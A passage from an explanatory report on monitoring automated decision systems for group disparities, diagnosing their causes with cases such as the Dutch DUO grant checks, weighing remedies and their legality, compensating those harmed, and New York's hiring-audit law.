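| Readmission accuracy, by sex | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Death accuracy, by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia accuracy, by sex | Widened | No clear difference |
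| Pneumonia calibration, by sex | Narrowed | Stable |

In the last row, the gap narrowed because the original model's risk estimates got worse for men. Updating the model improved the estimates more for men than for women, so the gap remained. Men had 91 percent of the operations, so an update designed to suit patients as a whole mostly suits men. An operator should therefore look at each group's figures as well as the gap, because the gap can shrink when predictions become equally bad for everyone.

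These were research models based on a widely used surgical risk calculator, not tools that the hospitals' doctors relied on. The researchers also tested many trends without formally correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 1 percent. Even with so many operations, they had too few patients in smaller racial groups to track those groups quarter by quarter.

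### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

The obvious way to monitor a system is to repeat the launch test every month. But false alarms add up, as they do with multiple comparisons. At the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one in twelve independent tests is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

If a fair system is tested every month at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years is 84 percent. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data and found far more false alarms than the tests' nominal level. They also tried halving the permitted false-alarm rate at each new test, which is a valid correction when nothing is changing but makes later tests very insensitive. By the tenth test, a result must have a p-value below about 0.00005 to raise an alarm.

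Separate monthly tests can also miss a gap that is too small to be significant in any one month but would be obvious over a year.

### Control charts

Manufacturers use control charts to notice when a process has changed. The simplest kind raises an alarm when one reading is unusually far from normal. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations.

Suppose a lender receives 3,200 applications a month from group A and 800 from group B, and approves about half. The approval gap is normally 2 points, and chance alone moves it by about 2 points from month to month (one standard deviation). The lender wants to know if it rises to 4 points. Each month it calculates:

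new total = old total + this month's gap − 2 − 1, or zero if that is negative

The 2 is the normal gap. The 1 is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up, and is usually half the rise the lender wants to detect. The alarm level is 10, or five standard deviations.

| Month | Gap (points) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
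| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 11, alarm |

A simple chart would raise an alarm only above 8 points, three standard deviations from normal, so it would have missed this change.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average waiting times for charts that detect shifts in either direction. A CUSUM with these settings takes about 10 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a simple chart takes 44. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings instead of one every 370. The simple chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so operators often run both.

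If the lender calculates the gap monthly, ten readings take ten months. Calculating it weekly only shortens this to nearly nine months. Each weekly reading covers about a quarter as many people, so chance variation roughly doubles and the same shift is only half a standard deviation. Detecting a shift that small takes 38 readings. False alarms also become more frequent, coming about every nine years instead of every 39.

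The main choice is the alarm level, because a higher one means fewer false alarms but longer delays. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested this on simulated hospital data, using a CUSUM of the gap in error rates. Each reading covered 1,200 patients, and a real change began at the twentieth reading. They ran each alarm level 48 times:

| Alarm level (standard deviations) | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average readings between false alarms |
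|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 readings | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 readings | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 readings | 11 | 52 |

These false-alarm rates are much higher than the textbook's. One likely reason is that the textbook's rates are for an operator who knows the normal average and variation, whereas Roy and colleagues estimated both from only eight readings. The errors also depended on the population. At the middle level, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An operator should therefore set the level using its own data, ideally from a long stable period, and reset it when the population changes.

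A monitor may also go off immediately. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a trial of CUSUM on 21 model-dataset pairs, after developers had adjusted the models to keep the gap below 0.1. The monitor flagged nine pairs within two readings because the adjustment had never worked. It flagged another five during a simulated change and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap peaked near 0.13 but didn't stay above 0.1 long enough to trigger the alarm.

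### A betting test

Chugg and colleagues propose a test that an operator can check at any time without inflating the false-alarm rate. The tester bets that the system is unfair, and large enough winnings are evidence that it is.

To test whether the lender favours group A, the tester pairs each applicant from A with one from B as they arrive. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. After each pair:

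new stake = old stake × (1 + 0.2 × (A's outcome − B's outcome))

The stake grows by 20 percent if the lender approves only the applicant from A, shrinks by 20 percent if it approves only the applicant from B, and stays the same if both get the same answer. The tester raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value.

Suppose the lender approves 50 percent of A and 40 percent of B. It approves only the applicant from A in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of pairs, and only the applicant from B in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent. After 300 pairs, the tester has typically won 90 bets and lost 60:

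1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

The alarm therefore goes off after about 300 pairs on average, which takes less than two weeks if group B has 800 applicants a month. The number varies widely by chance, though, and roughly one test in ten would need more than 600 pairs.

A simple example shows why the chance of a false alarm stays under 5 percent. If 1,000 testers each start with $1, bet against a fair lender and stop if they reach $20, equal approval rates make wins and losses equally likely and the same size. On average, the testers together still have $1,000, however long they play. If more than 50 of them typically reached $20, those testers alone would hold more than $1,000, which is impossible because nobody can have less than zero. So, on average, at most 5 percent of testers ever reach $20, no matter how often they check. Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring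 of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) sets out the general rule that the alarm level is 1 divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm, so a 1 percent chance requires the stake to grow 100-fold.

The 0.2 in the formula is the best choice for approval rates of 50 and 40 percent. If the rates were 50 and 45 percent, bets of 0.2 would make almost no money, and the tester might never notice the gap. Bets of 0.1 would detect it in about 1,200 pairs. Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier results, so the tester doesn't have to guess the right size.

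Adjusting the bets also helps when a system starts out fair. With fixed bets of 0.2, the typical stake falls to about a twentieth of its starting value after 300 fair pairs, so a gap that opens at that point takes about 600 more pairs to detect. Adjusted bets tend to stay small while there is no gap, which preserves more of the stake. Restarting the test with a fresh stake also works, but each restart adds another 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Even with adjusted bets, the test is certain to detect a gap only if the gap lasts.

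The tester can make a second series of bets that the lender favours group B. Each series must then reach 40 times its starting stake to raise an alarm, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. To ignore small gaps, the tester subtracts the largest acceptable gap from the difference in outcomes before multiplying by the bet size, such as 0.2. This makes the test slower. With well-chosen bets, detecting a gap 2 points above the acceptable limit would take about 7,000 pairs, or nine months for this lender. The CUSUM needs roughly as long to detect a similar change.

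### Monitors that report a running estimate

An alarm shows that something has probably changed, but the operator also needs to know how large the gap is. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of the gap, with error bounds, after every decision. Each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's experiments, which included a simulated bank.

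The bounds can be pointwise or uniform. Pointwise bounds have, for example, a 95 percent chance of containing the true gap at any given moment. Uniform bounds have a 95 percent chance of containing it at every moment, including in the future. If the lender approves 50 percent of 1,000 applicants in A and 40 percent of 1,000 in B, the pointwise bounds are about 10 ± 4 percentage points, and uniform bounds would be roughly twice as wide. An operator who checks the monitor constantly needs uniform bounds because, as Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness*, pointwise bounds will almost surely be wrong at some moment if the monitor runs long enough.

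Henzinger and colleagues assume that the probabilities behind the system's behaviour stay fixed, so their monitors suit a stable system better than a drifting one. An estimate based on the whole history also reacts slowly to change. If the lender has made 10,000 fair decisions in each group and then 1,000 with a 10-point gap, the overall gap is less than 1 point. Using only recent decisions solves this but makes the estimate less precise. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can predict long-run fairness without some assumption about how the system may change, since a system could behave one way for years and then switch.

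*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool of the same name that makes this kind of monitoring easier to set up. The user writes a fairness rule in one line, such as a maximum difference between two groups' approval rates, and chooses whether to use all past decisions or only recent ones. The tool plots the rates as data arrives and marks every breach of the limit with a red bar. It can also pull estimates based on little data towards an expected value, which reduces false alarms. But a rule like this depends on the estimate alone, so it lacks the betting test's guarantee.

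Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon on Google Play's content moderation decisions from December 2025. EU law requires the company to report these decisions to a public database. Software made more than 90 percent of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80 percent but rose to nearly 100 percent at weekends. The researchers suggest that a shortage of fluent moderators may explain such differences between languages. The study shows that outsiders can monitor a large system when its decisions are public, though it doesn't show that German speakers got worse decisions.

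### A monitoring plan

An operator should write its monitoring plan before launch. The lender's might look like this:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Measures | Approval rates, the share of reliable borrowers refused, and how often staff override the software |
| Groups | Six comparisons covering race, sex and combinations of the two |
| Window | One month, or one year for groups with fewer than 100 applicants a month |
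| Alarm level | A CUSUM total of five standard deviations |
| Late outcomes | Missed payments after six months, then defaults after two years |
| Response | A named senior manager replies within five working days and can suspend the software |

The lender should calculate approval rates from final decisions as well as from the software's recommendations. If staff accept the software's refusals for one group but override them for another, the recommendations alone won't show the difference in treatment.

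A small group's approval gap needs to be measured over a longer period. If a group has 80 applicants a month, chance alone moves its monthly gap by nearly 6 points. Measuring over a year reduces that to less than 2 points, but a serious problem could then go unnoticed for months. The lender can partly make up for this delay by reading a sample of the group's refused applications every month.

Tracking three measures for each of six comparisons takes 18 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm every 465 months on average, the lender should expect one across all the charts about every 26 months, which is manageable. With the betting test, the lender could keep the total false-alarm chance at 5 percent by requiring each stake to grow 360-fold instead of 20-fold. Because stakes grow exponentially, this only doubles the average wait in the earlier example, from about 300 to 600 pairs.

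Outcomes that take a long time to appear are harder to monitor. The lender won't know for a year or more who has repaid, and will learn this only for the people it approved. Until then, it can monitor missed payments, comparing loans of the same age. In March, loans made in January look safer than loans made the previous year because the borrowers have had less time to fall behind.

It may also be possible to estimate what is happening before outcomes arrive. Asiaee and Aryan show how to do this if features stay stable given outcome and group. Their disease model flags 60 percent of sick people and 10 percent of healthy ones. If it starts flagging 30 percent of group B, the share of that group with the disease must be:

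(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 40 percent

However, a new form that made healthy people look sick could also raise the flagging rate, and the formula would then wrongly give a higher disease rate. Ferrara notes that there are proven limits on how well anyone can judge fairness without outcomes, so the operator should check such estimates once it has the real outcomes.

The operator should run a full retest after events such as a new version of the model, a change in the rules or application form, or a sharp change in the market, even if no alarm has been raised. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites evidence that retraining on all past data affects fairness differently from retraining only on the latest batch. Before switching to a retrained model, the operator should compare it with the old version on the same people.

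The manager who responds needs the authority to stop the system as well as to ask its developers for an explanation. Researchers have not settled when a change in fairness justifies a pause, and *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists this among the unsolved problems for hospitals. The operator can still set its own limit in advance. For example, it could decide to suspend the system if the approval gap stays above 8 points for two months and nobody has found a legitimate reason.

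## What to do when a disparity is found

A test or an alarm can show that a system treats groups differently, but it can't explain why. The operator needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy, because the wrong remedy can leave the gap in place or widen it. Each of the common causes has a fairly simple test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the comparison on new cases | The gap mostly disappears |
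| Bad data | Check a random sample of each group's files against the original documents | One group's records have more errors or blanks |
| Wrong label | Compare people with the same score on another measure of what the programme is for | One group is sicker or better qualified at the same score |
| One feature | Give everyone the same value for that feature and score them again | Many decisions change, mostly in one group |
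| Threshold | Recalculate the gap at other thresholds | The gap is large only near the current threshold |
| Staff | Compare how staff treat people with the same score | Staff act on the score more often for one group |

The feature test should count changed decisions, because many score changes don't affect the decision. If the threshold is 0.60, someone who drops from 0.90 to 0.85 is still flagged, while someone who drops from 0.62 to 0.57 isn't. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) looks for these "flips" in individual hiring decisions. The operator can also use a list of flips to decide whose cases to review first.

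*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) concluded that software, staff discretion and poor data can act together to produce unequal results. It audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. The agency could not have diagnosed the problem alone because it lacked key information about how its vendor's software matched people to jobs.

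### Tracing one gap to its cause

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used its risk score to help choose whose grant for living away from home to check. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compared students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin at each stage. The figures for 2014 were:

| Stage | Likelihood for students with a non-European background, relative to Dutch origin |
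|---|---|
| The score puts the student in a high-risk category | 2.0 times |
| Staff select the student for a check | 6.2 times |
| The student gets a home visit that finds no misuse | 3.0 times |
| An appeal succeeds, among students who appeal | About the same |

Sampling error can't explain these gaps, because the data covered all 248,650 students receiving the grant.

Two of the three features in the score widened the gap. Students were rated a higher risk if they were at the lowest levels of vocational education or lived near their parents. At the two lowest vocational levels, 63 percent of students had a non-European background, compared with 13 percent at universities. Students with that background also more often lived near their parents. Age narrowed the gap, because younger students got more points and older students more often had a non-European background. Dropping age would probably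 have made the gap larger.

A stricter threshold would also have increased the disparity, because students with a non-European background made up 31 percent of the second-highest risk category and 44 percent of the highest.

Most of the gap arose after the scoring. If staff had treated high-risk students alike and low-risk students alike, the score could have made selection at most 2.0 times as likely for the non-European group. But among high-risk students, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Some of this may be because staff worked down the list from the highest score. But the non-European group was only about 2.7 times as likely as everyone else to be in the top category, well short of 6.2.

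Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It points to work instructions, such as one that excluded student housing from home visits. If students of Dutch origin lived in such housing more often, that rule alone would have widened the gap. The accounting firm PwC found that staff did more checks in areas with relatively many immigrants, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Replacing the score but keeping the instructions would not have fixed the larger problem.

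The label is the only possible cause that nobody could test properly. DUO had outcomes for only 3,179 students, as Holstege and colleagues note, and its random sample was too small to compare misuse between groups. The inspectors' evidence of misuse was also sometimes "very flimsy", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. The table therefore may not show more misuse among students with a non-European background, even though their checks rose more than their visits that found nothing.

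A careless tester could also have misread the data. In 2019, the non-European group was slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk score. DUO put many migrant students in a separate "unknown" category because their parents had no known address. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European migrants were still over-represented in the high-risk categories.

### Suspending or limiting the system

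An operator can suspend a system before knowing what caused the disparity, and some authorities can order a suspension. The Dutch education minister halted DUO's algorithm, and since June 2023 the agency has checked a random sample of students instead. Random checks will probably find less misuse per visit, but they spread the burden evenly and produce cleaner data. Suspension can fail if the replacement is also biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

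The operator can also make a flag less harmful. The education ministry's progress report for June 2026, *Stand van de Uitvoering*, describes a pilot in which DUO asked randomly chosen students by letter for proof of address, such as a rental contract. Many sent it, so DUO will make these letters a regular step before any more intrusive check. Whatever the gap between groups, a letter harms a wrongly chosen student far less than a home visit does.

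DUO is also working on a new risk model, although it does not yet have enough reliable data to validate one. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch state commission would prefer the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether.

### Correcting the data, the label or the features

If the disparity comes from incorrect records, the operator can correct them and retrain the model. The fix takes longer when the disparity comes from whom the operator chose to investigate, because correcting old files doesn't add data on people who were never checked. The operator may first need to spend months checking people at random to collect that data.

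Training the model to predict a better label can remove most of a gap, as it did in the American health care case. However, the model then predicts the old label less accurately, and the new label may have its own biases.

Dropping a feature works best when the feature adds much to the gap and little to accuracy. Replacing it can work even better; for example, a lender could use an applicant's own income instead of the neighbourhood average. Dropping a feature may not help if other features carry the same information, as in Rotterdam, and it may widen the gap if the feature was narrowing it, as age was at DUO. The operator should retrain the model without the feature and compare both versions on new cases.

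### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting aims to break the link between group and label in the training data. Each case gets this weight:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

Suppose employers called back 400 of 1,000 younger applicants and 200 of 1,000 older ones. Of all applicants, 50 percent are older, 30 percent got a callback, and 10 percent are older and got a callback. Each older applicant with a callback is counted as 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.5 cases, and each one without a callback as 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4 ≈ 0.88. Weighting younger applicants the same way makes the callback rate 30 percent in both groups. Resampling has a similar effect, but it duplicates or drops cases instead of weighting them.

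Both methods require access to the training process, which operators that buy software often don't have. Amsterdam had access, but its reweighted model looked balanced only until the city tried it on new applicants.

Sariola, Button and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), found that rebalanced data can also hide bias from the tester. They used callbacks from a large experiment that sent US employers made-up applications from comparable older and younger people. Models trained on rebalanced data looked unbiased on the usual measures, but still showed a gap of about 10 percentage points after the researchers corrected the test data for the employers' bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reported that the measured discrimination changed direction under some conditions.

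Removing rejected applicants from the test data can hide bias, as the callback example shows. Employers called back 400 of 1,000 younger applicants and 200 of 1,000 older ones. Assume that the two groups are equally qualified, and that a tester drops 500 of the rejected older applicants. The callback rate is then 40 percent for both groups, so a model that copied the employers perfectly would have equal selection rates and no errors on this data. Among all 2,000 applicants, it would still choose 400 younger people and only 200 older ones. An operator should therefore test on the real mix of applicants and, if possible, against a label that doesn't come from the biased decisions.

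### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people rejected in A | 25 | 50 |
| Unqualified people accepted in A | 75 | 50 |
| Qualified people rejected in B | 75 | 55 |
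| Unqualified people accepted in B | 25 | 45 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 200 |
| Selected in A | 300 | 250 |
| Selected in B | 200 | 240 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Both models are 80 percent accurate, but only the second passes the four-fifths rule. Ordinary training could produce either one, because overall accuracy doesn't depend on which people the mistakes affect.

To search for a better model, developers train many versions with different features, settings and random starting points. They discard those that are clearly less accurate, then pick the remaining model with the smallest disparity between groups. They need data on people's group membership to compare the models, but not to score people with the chosen one.

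*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to search for less discriminatory models. Under US disparate impact law, a practice that serves a real business need can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need equally well. According to the paper, finding the least discriminatory model is hard, but some effort will "almost certainly" turn up one that improves on the original. That seems plausible for most systems, since few are as accurate as they could be. It also makes sense for the company to do the searching, because the person suing usually has neither the data nor the models.

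The main danger in searching for a model with a smaller gap is that the improvement disappears on new data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites earlier researchers who warned of this problem and called it "D-hacking". Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 5 points, and chance moves each measured gap by about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking model will appear to have a gap of about zero. The lender would announce a success and then find the 5-point gap among its next applicants. In practice, developers test the models on the same people, so the errors overlap and picking the best-looking model understates the gap by less. The lender can avoid this mistake by measuring the chosen model once on cases not used in the search.

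A search also changes who gets selected. If the operator switches from Model 1 to Model 2, at least 50 people in A who would have been selected no longer will be, although Model 2 is no more accurate. The operator should be able to explain the switch to them.

### Adjusting thresholds by group

The most direct fix is to keep the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. An operator that can see the scores and knows each person's group can do this even with a vendor's software.

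*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, the September 2026 evaluation, tested this on 21 combinations of model and dataset. They covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and education. A free tool chose thresholds to equalise selection rates. The gap is the difference in selection rates between the most and least selected groups:

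| Gap before | Combinations | Narrowed | Widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The best results came from law school data, where one model's gap fell from 33 points to 1. One of the worst came from a model based on the COMPAS data, whose gap rose from 55 to 71 points. But that test included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so changing one prediction could move the Native American rate from 0 to 100 percent. Among groups of at least 30 people, the model's gap fell from 39 to 19 points.

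With that minimum size, thresholds narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps. The exception was a model of students' maths results, whose gap grew from 24 to 36 points. The tool had chosen its thresholds using the model's training records, which the model had almost memorised. When the researcher set aside other records for choosing the thresholds, the gap fell below 1 point.

There is less evidence of harm to systems that were already nearly fair. All four cases involve loans and compare income bands or types of business, rather than race or sex. The largest increase in a gap was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. When the tool equalised error rates instead, the gap in error rates for the same farm-loan model rose from 7 to 18 points. The success rate for large gaps is also less certain than it looks, because two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. Counting that data once gives six successes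 out of 11, or seven out of 12 before applying any minimum group size.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law school data, one model lost 16 percentage points and another lost only 1, though the gap shrank by almost the same amount for both. Part of the loss came from the tool's general method of choosing thresholds, not from the fairness requirement.

Removing a disparity can leave every group worse off. A consumer-loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Adjusting the thresholds brought the ratio close to 1, but the model then predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income band, up from less than 4 percent. Only 20 percent of borrowers defaulted. A lender that relied on the new predictions would refuse far more people in every band. An operator should therefore check each group's selection rate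 as well as the ratio.

### When the remedy may be discrimination

Giving each group its own threshold means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Someone in group A with a score of 0.58 could lose a job to someone in group B with 0.55, and would have reason to complain of direct discrimination. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) describes this as a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals.

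The law is strictest in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues that courts would probably treat most methods for equalising group results as affirmative action, and that good intentions wouldn't make them legal. The Supreme Court has since ended race-based university admissions. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) concludes that an algorithm designed to favour a disadvantaged group would now probably be illegal in the US, but that similar systems could be easier to justify in the EU.

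EU law limits how a disparity can be corrected. A Dutch guide, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), treats any explicit use of a protected trait in an algorithm as direct discrimination unless a statutory exception applies. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) compares group thresholds to quotas, although it says a preference used only to break ties may be lawful. It also says any method that forces equal selection rates when base rates differ creates a hidden quota. Reweighting could therefore face the same objection, even though the finished model never uses the trait.

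An operator that leaves a biased system uncorrected may be committing indirect discrimination. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) warns that strict limits on corrections could force operators to break basic non-discrimination rules. It proposes allowing corrections at any stage if people meaningfully review the results, so that individual circumstances, such as a single parent's hardship, still count.

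The argument for separate thresholds is strongest when the same score means different things for different groups, as COMPAS scores did for women and men, because separate thresholds would correct that error. If the scores are equally accurate for both groups, separate thresholds favour one group over the other, and the quota objection is much harder to answer. Because the law is uncertain, an operator should try better data, labels and models first, and get legal advice before using separate thresholds.

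### Repairing the harm already done

Fixing a system doesn't help the people it has already harmed. The operator also has to find them, review the decisions made about them and compensate them. It should contact them rather than wait for complaints, since most won't know that software played a part.

The DUO case shows how much work it takes to reverse past decisions. A court ruled that the agency couldn't use evidence it had obtained unlawfully through indirectly discriminatory selection, according to the ministry's letter *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and reclaimed grant that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. Several dozen students received the first €200,000 of the planned €61 million in early 2025, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination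 by DUO* (2025). DUO then reviewed about 10,000 files and began the main round of reversals that September, starting with the simplest cases. It couldn't always reach people because contact details were missing or out of date.

In April 2026 the minister accepted that the state was liable for the harm and announced compensation on top of the repayments. The letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), divides the students into three groups:

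| Group | Number of people | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit, no penalty | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Home visit and penalty | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Home visit during trials from 2009 to 2012 | Up to 4,000 | The same amounts, but only if they come forward |

DUO can't reliably identify the people in the last group, so it can't contact them. Operators should record whom a system selects, even during a trial. They could store these records separately from everyday files so that staff can't hold an old flag against someone.

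The flat payments are quicker than individual assessments, in which students must prove their losses and could end up with less. Even so, about half of the €80 million budget will go on running the scheme, which should finish in 2030. The budget includes €4 million for independent legal help. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students doubt that it can be objective.

Some of the money will go to students who did break the rules. The government accepts this because it assumes that all the penalties were based on unlawfully obtained evidence. Boomsma (2026), in *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, agreed that people wrongly labelled as fraudsters deserve compensation but objected to the planned €2,000 payments. The objection is understandable, but DUO would have to reopen thousands of old cases to tell who broke the rules and who was wrongly accused, and it would have to rely on evidence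 it should never have collected.

When a system grants something people want, its victims are harder to find because they received no penalty. A lender could run its past applications through the corrected system, list the people it would now approve, and invite them to apply again. An employer usually can't reopen a job it filled two years ago, so it may have to offer money or an interview for the next vacancy.

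## Who runs the test: operators, vendors, auditors and outsiders

The operator isn't the only one who can test a decision system. Its vendor can do so too, as can an auditor hired for the purpose, or outsiders such as researchers and journalists. They differ in what they know, what they can see and what they stand to gain:

| Tester | Knows best | Often can't see | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own staff | How colleagues use the scores and what happens to people afterwards | How the vendor built the model | Prevent harm and lawsuits, but also avoid finding a problem the employer would have to fix |
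| Vendor | The model, its training data and results across many clients | What each client does with the scores | Keep clients, who may leave after a bad result |
| Hired auditor | Testing methods and how other systems perform | Whatever the client or vendor withholds | Protect its reputation, but also get hired again |
| Outsiders | What affected people report | The model, the data and the outcomes | Expose problems, since a clean result attracts less attention |

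No single tester is enough. Rotterdam's staff had a script for testing their fraud model but never ran it. The hiring vendor pymetrics tested its software but missed the disparities that outside researchers later found.

### How many hospitals test their own models

The best figures on testing by operators come from US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report a national survey that asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated for bias using their own data. Among hospitals that used such models, the answers were:

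| Models tested for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most | 44% | 57% |
| Some or few | 29% | 17% |

The share of hospitals that tested at least one model barely changed, so the improvement came mostly from hospitals testing more of their models. In 2024, 21 percent of hospitals didn't know whether they had tested any, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology. That leaves about 5 percent that said they tested none.

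According to a University of Minnesota summary of research on the same 2023 survey, only 44 percent of hospitals evaluated their models for bias, but that figure excludes hospitals that tested only some of their models.

Hospitals with fewer resources test less. In 2024, 62 percent of hospitals that belonged to a larger system tested all or most of their models for bias, compared with 31 percent of independent hospitals. Independent hospitals were also less likely to build models themselves (23 percent versus 55 percent), so they probably have fewer staff who could run a test.

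Vendors could help hospitals test predictive models for bias. In 2025, 74 percent of hospitals using these models got at least some of them from the company that supplies their electronic records (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). That company could build a bias test into its software for each hospital to run on its own patients' data. Someone other than the vendor should check the test's design, since the vendor would be testing its own product.

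The survey figures may make testing look better than it is. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024, though Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this. Hospitals were not asked what their tests found or whether they acted on the results. "Evaluated" can also mean different things. In a smaller survey of 25 health system executives, reported by Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92 percent said their organisations evaluated outside AI tools before using them. Their methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots.

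### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require outside bias audits of commercial decision systems. Its Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), published by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, sets out employers' duties. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year. The employer must publish a summary with the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the software, that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics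 the software will assess.

The law doesn't set a passing score or require any action on the results, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency enforces them. The required audit doesn't cover age or disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### How few employers publish an audit

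In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audits the way a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

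The students often had trouble telling the audits apart from privacy notices, diversity statements and pay reports. Of the documents they thought might be bias audits, only 31 percent were. A real applicant would probably do worse, since the students had received training.

The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also drew it from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, so the rate among other employers may be even lower.

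A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Software falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of staff. So only one of two employers using the same software might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't cover them.

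Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe a situation in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. Employers that publish no audit may not use automated decision software, may have decided that the rules don't cover theirs, or may have an audit they would rather not show.

At least some seem to be in the last group. In a related study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, although it may have done so only because it had stopped using the software in New York.

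Hiding a bad result can make financial sense. At $1,500 a day, a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, about 18 months, and found more audits but not many more employers. They found audits for roughly 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of these companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software doesn't score people, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies are breaking the law. Still, it's hard to believe that so few large employers use software the law was meant to cover.

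### What the published audits show

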